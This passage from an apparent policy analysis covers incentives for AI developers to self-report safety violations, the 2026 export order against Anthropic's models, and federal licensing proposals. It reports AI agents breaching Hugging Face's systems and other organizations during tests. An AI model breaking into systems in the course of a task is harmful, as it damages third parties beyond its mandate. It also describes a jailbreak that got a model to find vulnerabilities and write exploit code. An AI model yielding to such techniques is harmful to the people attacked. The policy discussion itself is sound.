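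It is harder to say why companies reported so little. They may have hidden their serious violations, or looked only for the easy ones. The policy also excludes violations that may cause serious harm, so a company with a dangerous leak had less reason to come forward. An AI safe harbor that copied this exclusion would receive reports about machine tools but few about anthrax, even though the government most needs the reports about anthrax.

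The condition predicts that companies become more willing to report as p rises, but researchers disagree about whether enforcement has this effect. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that recent enforcement made companies more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compares all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 others that the government had caught. It reports no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy.

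The second study's design may explain part of the disagreement. Its comparison group consists of companies whose violations were already known, and inspectors had probably visited many of them, which would make any effect of inspections on disclosure hard to detect. Neither study assigned inspections at random, so the question remains open, but the theory and the first study together give a reasonable case for backing any AI scheme with a credible threat of detection.

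Disclosure is useful only if behavior also improves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that facilities under the Clean Air Act that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less, giving them an "inspection holiday". Both effects were clear among facilities with good compliance records, but they found no such evidence for those with poor records. They also note that most research finds little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvements.

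An AI agency could reasonably infer that it should offer lighter supervision only after a developer has built a good record. But the EPA's experience with pollution is a limited guide to regulating model outputs. The EPA had thousands of facilities to compare, could measure many emissions directly, and had decades of enforcement to make its threats credible. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the agencies have no enforcement record on model outputs.

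### Cartels and the race to confess

Competition authorities get much better results from a different kind of leniency. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has offered full immunity from criminal charges to the first qualifying cartel member to confess, provided it cooperates. The second to confess doesn't get the same deal, so each member has to worry about the others confessing first, as well as about investigators.

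The race raises p, the chance of exposure. At a 50 percent discount, the developer in the example would report only if it thought p was at least 55 percent. A chance that high is implausible for a secret known only inside one company, but quite plausible for a secret shared by five rivals who could each escape punishment by revealing it.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analyzed 20 years of US cartel cases. He estimated that the leniency policy raised the cartel detection rate by about 60 percent and lowered the formation rate by a similar share. These figures depend on a model of cartel behavior, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, but they are still the most encouraging evidence that leniency can reveal serious wrongdoing as well as paperwork errors.

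Most of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to AI. A developer whose model gives out controlled information has no co-conspirators, and it may not have intended any violation. The people most able to expose it are its own employees, outside testers, and researchers who find the same weakness. Protecting and perhaps paying those people would come closer to recreating the race than offering immunity only to the company.

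When one jailbreak works on several models, the second and third developers to report it should get protection as well as the first, because the government needs each developer to check its own logs and repair its own model. Cartel cases are different because the first confession may provide enough evidence against every member.

### Promises without a reward

Developers have also promised to do many of these things without a legal incentive. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them.

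The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies published more than what they did. Wang and colleagues used only information the companies had made public by the end of 2024, and gave a zero when they found none. A company might have a good reason to keep its security measures secret, and only one of the commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies do little model development, so a promise about model weights hardly applied to them. Apple had been a signatory for only about five months.

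The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't confirm many of the promises, not that half of them were broken. It also shows that the White House had created no mechanism for monitoring them. It doesn't test a safe harbor, because the companies gained no legal protection by complying and faced no penalty if they didn't.

Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that fit the company's role and that the public can verify. A safe harbor for weapons information would have to adapt the public verification, because publishing the evidence could itself be an unlawful release. An agency could instead confirm that a developer had submitted its test results and fixed the problems it found, without describing the model's answers.

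### Faster licenses and government contracts

If penalty relief can't make reporting worthwhile, the government could offer other benefits. In the original example with a 50 percent discount, a benefit worth $20 million would make the developer indifferent between reporting and not reporting.

Faster licensing could easily be worth that much. If waiting a month for an export authorization cost a developer $30 million in sales, removing the delay would be worth more than a full waiver of the $2 million it expects to pay for staying silent. Faster licensing would also help a developer that has never broken the rules, so it rewards testing as well as reporting.

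The agencies should give faster licensing to all companies that take part in the program, including those that test properly and find nothing. If only companies that reported violations got faster licensing, a developer whose model leaks controlled information would get its next license sooner than a careful competitor. However, BIS can't give every participant priority unless it hires more licensing staff.

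The government could also prefer participating companies when it buys AI. Brundage and colleagues want procurement rules to require audits of frontier AI, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defense. They also suggest requiring frontier companies to show explicit insurance cover for AI risks before selling to the government. An insurer that expected to pay for a concealed violation would have its own reasons to ask about testing.

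A procurement preference doesn't help a developer that doesn't sell to the government, and it could hurt one that does. A contracting officer who learned that a company's model had described a weapon might buy from a competitor that had never checked its own model. The rule would need to state that a protected report can't count against the bidder.

### Antitrust protection

Rival developers may worry that sharing information about dangerous capabilities, or agreeing to delay a release, would violate antitrust law. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee to address this concern. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance in good faith to deal with listed AI security risks, including a model that substantially helps someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear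 or offensive cyber weapon.

This would extend antitrust protection to the weapons information that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act rarely covers. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, training or testing of a model if they first gave the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction.

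To use the protection, a company would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and only for a security purpose. The exemption for sharing information wouldn't cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information. The Attorney General or the FTC could still ask a court to stop an arrangement they thought unreasonably anticompetitive.

Notices would receive unusually favorable treatment. Officials could use a notice, and information derived from it that would reveal its substance, only to decide whether to seek such an injunction. They would also have to withhold it from public-records requests. On a plain reading, prosecutors couldn't use it to build an export case. This is close to the use limitation a reporting developer wants, but it would cover only notices about a coordinated delay.

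Latta's proposal doesn't change the export rules, so a developer that sent the anthrax answer to a competitor's British engineer could still violate the ITAR. Companies also wouldn't have to report anything to the government before exchanging information, so the exemption would help them cooperate but do little to reward disclosure. Congress doesn't appear to have enacted the proposal. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which discusses events as late as September 2026, still describes the leading labs as asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbor.

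Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, a lab would have to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule in return for the antitrust protection, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank's main concern is competition with China. It cites figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones.

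The exchange shows how Congress could attach a public benefit to a legal protection, but it would fit poorly with a safe harbor for controlled information. A developer that published its model's weights could no longer control the model's answers, and the release might itself be an unlawful export. The developer would reduce its antitrust risk but take on new export-control risk, unless the evaluation covered controlled information and BIS and DDTC agreed to respect the result.

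The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the open-weight models must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not a threat to the labs' intellectual property. It thinks a narrow range of models meets these conditions. It would be simpler to make antitrust protection depend on testing and confidential reporting, and leave the decision about open weights to a separate law.

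### When forgiveness makes companies careless

A generous safe harbor creates moral hazard: people protected from the consequences of a mistake take less care to avoid it. Suppose a developer could prevent a weakness by spending $1.5 million before release. Without a safe harbor, it expects to pay $2 million if it leaves the weakness in place, so prevention is worthwhile. If the government offers a full waiver and simplifies reporting so that it costs $500,000, the developer does better by releasing the model, reporting the weakness and fixing it later.

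Evidence for this comes from pollution law. Some US states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential or gave companies immunity for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, which they attribute to a weaker incentive to prevent pollution. This pattern is what the theory predicts, though states chose their own laws, so other differences between them might explain part of it.

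The government could charge a small penalty to restore the incentive. If reporting costs $500,000, a penalty of up to $1.5 million, a discount of about 96 percent, would bring the total to no more than the $2 million expected cost of staying silent. But the government would have to guess p, the developer's estimate of its chance of getting caught. If that estimate were 3 percent instead of 5, the expected cost of silence would be only $1.2 million, and the developer wouldn't report if doing so cost $2 million.

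For the most dangerous information, it seems better to set the penalty a little too low and protect against carelessness in other ways. Besides requiring testing before release, the agencies could recover what a company gained from noncompliance, as the EPA does. For an AI developer, that gain would more likely be the profit from launching a month early by skipping the test, and rarely the $20 subscription.

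### The advantage of size

*Corporate self policing and the environment* also suggests that large companies were more likely than small ones to use the Audit Policy. The reporting condition plausibly explains this, because much of the cost of a report is fixed. A small developer needs the same export lawyer and weapons expert as a large one, but could only afford to pay a much smaller penalty.

Suppose a startup has assets of $5 million, so no penalty can cost it more than that. At a 5 percent chance of detection, staying silent costs it at most $250,000 on average. If a report costs $500,000, the startup won't file one even with a full waiver of the penalty. A large developer facing the $40 million penalty and the same filing costs would file.

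A larger fine can't fix this, because the startup couldn't pay it. The government would have to make reporting cheaper, for example by paying to classify the answers and accepting a short standard form. It could also fund independent testers for small developers, which would help them look for problems as well as report them. Faster licensing and procurement preferences would help them less, because a startup may not have foreign testers or government contracts.

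Some inequality may be tolerable while only a few large companies can build the most capable models. It would matter more if smaller developers caught up, or if customers and insurers came to expect every developer to have a safe harbor.

### The inquiries of 2026

Developers also consider whether a disclosure will bring more investigators. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during tests. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Later that month, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that included OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

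In *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), Axios reported that the FTC's investigation was already under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so that disclosure can't have started it. The companies' disclosures may still have changed what the FTC asked about.

Hawley's inquiry is more closely connected to the incident. OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents were the likely cause may well have made an inquiry into the company easier to open. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the attacker, so someone else might have traced the agents to OpenAI, and concealment would then have looked far worse.

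In the reporting condition, p, the chance of detection, is high for a breach with an angry victim. A foreign user who gets a weapon design from a chatbot has no reason to complain, so a developer deciding whether to report that kind of breach would learn little about its own chance of detection from OpenAI's experience.

If a report raised the chance of an official inquiry by 10 percentage points, and an inquiry cost $10 million in legal fees and managers' time, the report would cost the developer another $1 million on average. In the original example, that is enough to make reporting not worthwhile even with a full waiver. A promise from BIS would do little to reduce this cost, because BIS can't stop the FTC from opening an investigation or a Senate committee from issuing a subpoena. A statute could restrict how agencies use a report, but Congress would be much less likely to restrict its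 own inquiries.

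## Voluntary review and the 2026 export order against Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review for the most capable AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to force two such models off the market. Their developer, Anthropic, had voluntarily let the government test its models for nearly two years. The episode is the closest thing to a test of a voluntary scheme that offers developers no safe harbor.

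### CAISI's testing agreements

Voluntary review began with agreements between developers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out some frontier developers and had no provision for informing the public about the tests.

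A month before the president's order, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that he probably couldn't make such testing mandatory. They thought his best option was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize defense contracts and collect information about industry, but they doubted that it lets the government force a developer to hand over a model. They expected developers to accept a test two or three weeks before release anyway, because no company would want to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks, and because a working voluntary system might prevent a mandatory one. They didn't discuss export controls, the power the government later used.

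CAISI has little money for this work. Its operating budget is $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

### What Executive Order 14409 offers a developer

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as covered frontier models.

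The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days cover only the time before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

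The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that explained how to weaponize anthrax but was poor at hacking wouldn't be a covered model. The order therefore doesn't help developers worried about most of the information that the export rules and the Atomic Energy Act restrict.

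Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the agencies, and Ropes & Gray advises developers to read them carefully before opting in. The word "use" seems to mean that officials can't exploit the developer's model for other purposes. It could also support a promise that testers won't pass their findings to enforcement agents, but that reading is less natural, and the order doesn't mention enforcement.

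### Whether taking part protects a developer

Nothing in the order's text protects participants from enforcement, including Section 3, which creates the framework. Section 5 preserves every department's legal authority, so BIS and DDTC keep all their powers over a developer that takes part. Under the same section, the order creates no right enforceable in court. If an agency broke its confidentiality promises, the developer couldn't sue under the order, though a separate signed agreement might give it a claim. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking, with no exception for developers in the review.

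The licensing clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore can't rely on the framework to require a license, but the clause doesn't stop them from requiring one under another law, as Commerce did on June 12.

### From release to removal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Fable was for general use, while Anthropic gave the less restricted Mythos only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch.

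At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

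More than 120 security and technology professionals signed a June 14 open letter asking the government to lift the export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order.

On June 26, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time".

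On June 30, Commerce removed the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, but if CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, it's harder to see why the models had to be taken down.

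The final letter came with conditions. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can bring the license requirement back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane found no criteria for that decision in the letter, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. (The firm represented Legion in its lawsuit, so it isn't a neutral reader.)

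### What set off the order

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older models. Anthropic called the technique a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked a single behavior rather than the model's cyber abilities in general. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

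The government's case comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts Sacks's version of events in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that the administration issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor describes a second concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

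Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a House committee a third explanation for the order in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

These accounts conflict most on whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the flaw first. Anthropic says that by June 12 the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it mentions no request to fix or withdraw the model in either of its statements. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether Anthropic had been given that chance and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). No public document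 settles either point. CAISI could easily repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, and the government hasn't published a rebuttal.

One problem was that nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared standard might have avoided the export controls. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

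### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS that one company now needs a license for certain activities. BIS has sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China for years, but it had never used one so broadly. Early commentators had to guess at the legal authority for the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed to BIS's powers over weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein found the order "facially plausible" under the EAR, though he doubted that remote use of a model is an export.

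Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It cited two other provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

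The first provision fits the order's scope poorly because it covers a list of countries, while the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown thinks Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for extending such a finding to the whole world.

The second has procedural conditions. The Act requires Commerce to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology, and the House members asked whether it had done so. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one. That may be true of such letters, but it doesn't obviously answer the members' question about the Act.

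Both provisions also depend on treating access to a model as an export, which BIS's opinions on cloud services had seemed to rule out. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments against Commerce. First, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Second, the deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. Fable's users see neither the model's weights nor its code.

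Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard piece answers that if laborious reconstruction doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it shouldn't do so for a model either. That seems right on the current text. The House also appears to have doubted BIS's power here, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

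The Harvard piece also suggests that Fable counted as published because it was widely available. This defense is weaker because it is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the model.

Rozenshtein also raised the theory that a model's individual answers can be controlled technology, which matters more for a safe harbor. But the letter named the two models and not any class of answers, so it gives a developer almost no guidance on whether BIS would treat a single answer about a radar component as an export.

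No court has ruled on these issues. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and had its models back in 18 days, probably sooner than a full lawsuit would have allowed. Even a good legal argument is of little help to a developer that has 90 minutes to comply.

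### What the order shows about voluntary schemes

Cooperation before the release didn't prevent the order. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Even if Anthropic had fully complied with the new framework, Commerce would still have had the power to send the letter.

Kessler's testimony gives developers another reason to worry about what they show testers. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, CAISI. He didn't say that CAISI's earlier work on Fable had led to the order. But CAISI, which tests models by voluntary agreement, can evidently supply the analysis for restricting them, and nothing in Executive Order 14409 prevents this. Its tests can also help a developer, as they apparently did when it examined the new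 safeguards.

The settlement makes the problem worse for Anthropic. The company has promised to tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks, and Commerce has kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change. A serious new jailbreak would be such a change, so Anthropic must report facts that could bring the order back, and officials have made no promise about how they will use them.

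Amazon, not Anthropic, reported this flaw, so the episode doesn't prove that the government punishes developers for reporting their own flaws. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act, Commerce penalized a failure to fix the flaw, and it might have treated a developer that both reported and fixed a flaw much more leniently. If Anthropic is right that the finding was minor, Commerce overreacted, which would worry a self-reporting developer more. The public record doesn't show which account is closer to the truth.

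The order also predates the framework, so it can't show how officials treat companies that use the framework. Another company might not have received the letter. The dispute over military use of Claude had led the Defense Department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

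The episode offers some evidence on how likely a developer is to be caught if it stays silent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, yet the findings of Amazon's researchers reached the government. A developer that keeps quiet about a jailbreak in a popular model has to expect that a customer or business partner will find it too. Others are less likely to discover an answer containing controlled information that only one foreign user has seen.

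### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had read it, or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed the open questions, including how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary.

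Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly covers closed models with the strongest cyber abilities but not open models.

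On August 3, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked for a public framework. They wanted to know how officials will decide that a model is a national security risk, which agencies will decide, whether independent experts will take part, and how a developer can appeal or fix a problem. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. The appeals question matters most for a safe harbor, because Anthropic had no formal way to contest the June order except a lawsuit.

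The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it released, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview the big companies got.

A columnist at Semafor defends the secrecy, arguing partly that the government has no mature safety standard to publish yet. He thinks the review mostly gives officials a head start on new cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why a developer can't read the rules on confidentiality, appeals and enforcement, which would reveal nothing about hacking.

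### Changes to December 2026

In the autumn, the administration turned toward having AI companies police themselves. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

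According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on December 3 that the companies would hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

The accord covers chemical and biological risks that the June order leaves out, but published accounts of it mention no legal protection for the companies that signed. Their auditors will soon record what the models can do, and some of those records may contain controlled information. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who opened the investigation of several of them. The task force's report is due about the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after the president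 announced it, based on Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Whether participation is voluntary

On one reading, developers cooperate seriously because the government retains its power over them. Developers scored badly on their 2023 commitments to the White House, and those that fell short faced no consequences. Within 18 days of the June order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, promised the government earlier access to its models, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Research on the EPA's Audit Policy also gives some support to the idea that companies disclose more when they take enforcement seriously.

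Others read the same power as making participation compulsory. Spencer Fane calls the framework "coercive in practice", and HSF Kramer calls it "not-so voluntary". Campus Technology adds that the government can apply pressure through contracts, research funding and access to classified work. The strongest evidence is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the pathway in the June order.

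OpenAI's conduct fits both readings. On June 26, without any export order, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, but said such reviews weren't sustainable. After the wider release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. OpenAI probably thought a staged release was sensible and also took into account what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

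The two readings rest on the same facts but differ over whether the government should change the costs or the benefits of joining the review. Suppose an order like the one in June would cost a developer $300 million, and taking part in the review would cost $15 million in staff time and delay. A developer whose only motive is to avoid an order would join if the review lowered the chance of one by at least 5 percentage points.

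| Government's approach | Chance of an order if it stays out | Chance if it takes part | Average saving from taking part | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat and no protection | 10% | 8% | $6 million | No |
| Threatens those that stay out | 20% | 8% | $36 million | Yes |
| Protects those that take part | 10% | 3% | $21 million | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference between two policies that both get developers to join the review. Kessler's remark belongs in the second row, and a safe harbor would belong in the third. A developer that joins under the threat is as exposed as before, so it has good reason to hand over the model, answer the questions it gets, and volunteer nothing else. To learn about flaws that its own testers would miss, the government has to make it safer for developers to disclose them.

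BIS could do some of this without giving up its emergency power. It could promise participants that before it sends an "is informed" letter, it will show them the evidence and give them a few days to block the behavior, unless the danger is too urgent. If that rule had existed in June, there would at least be a record of what Commerce asked Anthropic to fix and how Anthropic responded.

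## Mandatory licensing and mixed schemes compared with a voluntary safe harbor

A developer can decline a voluntary safe harbor and release its model anyway, and the government can usually only penalize it afterward. Under mandatory licensing, the developer needs government approval before it releases a covered model, or sometimes even before it trains one. Export law already requires a license for single transfers, such as sending controlled missile data abroad, whereas a model license would apply to the system that produces the data.

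### How a license works

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call such a rule approval regulation. They would apply it at three points: training a model, releasing its weights, and giving customers access over the internet. At each point the process would have roughly the same steps:

1. Threshold: the law defines which models need a license, usually by the computing power used in training.
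2. Application: the developer tells the agency what it wants to do, before doing it.
3. Evidence: the developer submits test results, an analysis of likely threats, and a plan for dealing with them. It has to show that the model is safe enough.
4. Decision: the agency approves, refuses or asks for more evidence.
5. Conditions: approval may depend on particular filters, vetted users or continued monitoring.
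6. Appeal: a developer that disagrees can ask for a hearing and then go to court.
7. Revocation: the agency can withdraw approval if the developer breaks the conditions or new dangers appear.

Mark and Scher model AI licensing on three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research through human trials and keeps monitoring it after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it. An approved aircraft design stays the same for years, but developers constantly change a model and its filters, so an AI license would need a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new application.

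A licensing scheme would also need a rule for when the agency misses its evaluation deadline. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the agency has enough staff to evaluate only 12. If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, eight of the 20 models reach the public without a finished evaluation. If they must wait for approval, the backlog grows by eight models a year and the delays become very expensive.

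Under a license, a model stays off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe. Many proposals that people call licensing are milder. A mandatory test or report gives officials information but leaves the release decision with the developer. A stop order lets officials block a release, but only if they can show that the model is dangerous.

### Who could stop a release under the 2026 proposals

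By this definition, none of the four main proposals of 2026 is a licensing scheme. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote two of them, the June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). OpenAI published the third, a blueprint, in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and criticizes it provision by provision. Anthropic showed lawmakers the fourth, a draft bill, in the autumn, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

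| Proposal | Who can stop a release | Showing needed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Great American AI Act draft | Apparently nobody | None | Split into 11 bills; its safety rules moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Early private draft |
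| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None; CAISI must evaluate the model, but can't block it | Company proposal |

The FRONTIER Act is a bill that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer couldn't develop, deploy or operate one without registering. This requirement resembles a license, but the company would only have to provide its names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay a fee, without submitting any evidence about the model.

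The duties increase with size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. Because a developer must meet both tests, a laboratory with no product could spend $3 billion and stay out of this tier. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to hire an independent verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

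The bill's only real licenses are for these verifiers. To get one, a verifier would submit a testing plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and prove its independence from the industry. It would lose the license if its methods became obsolete. A verifier couldn't block a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

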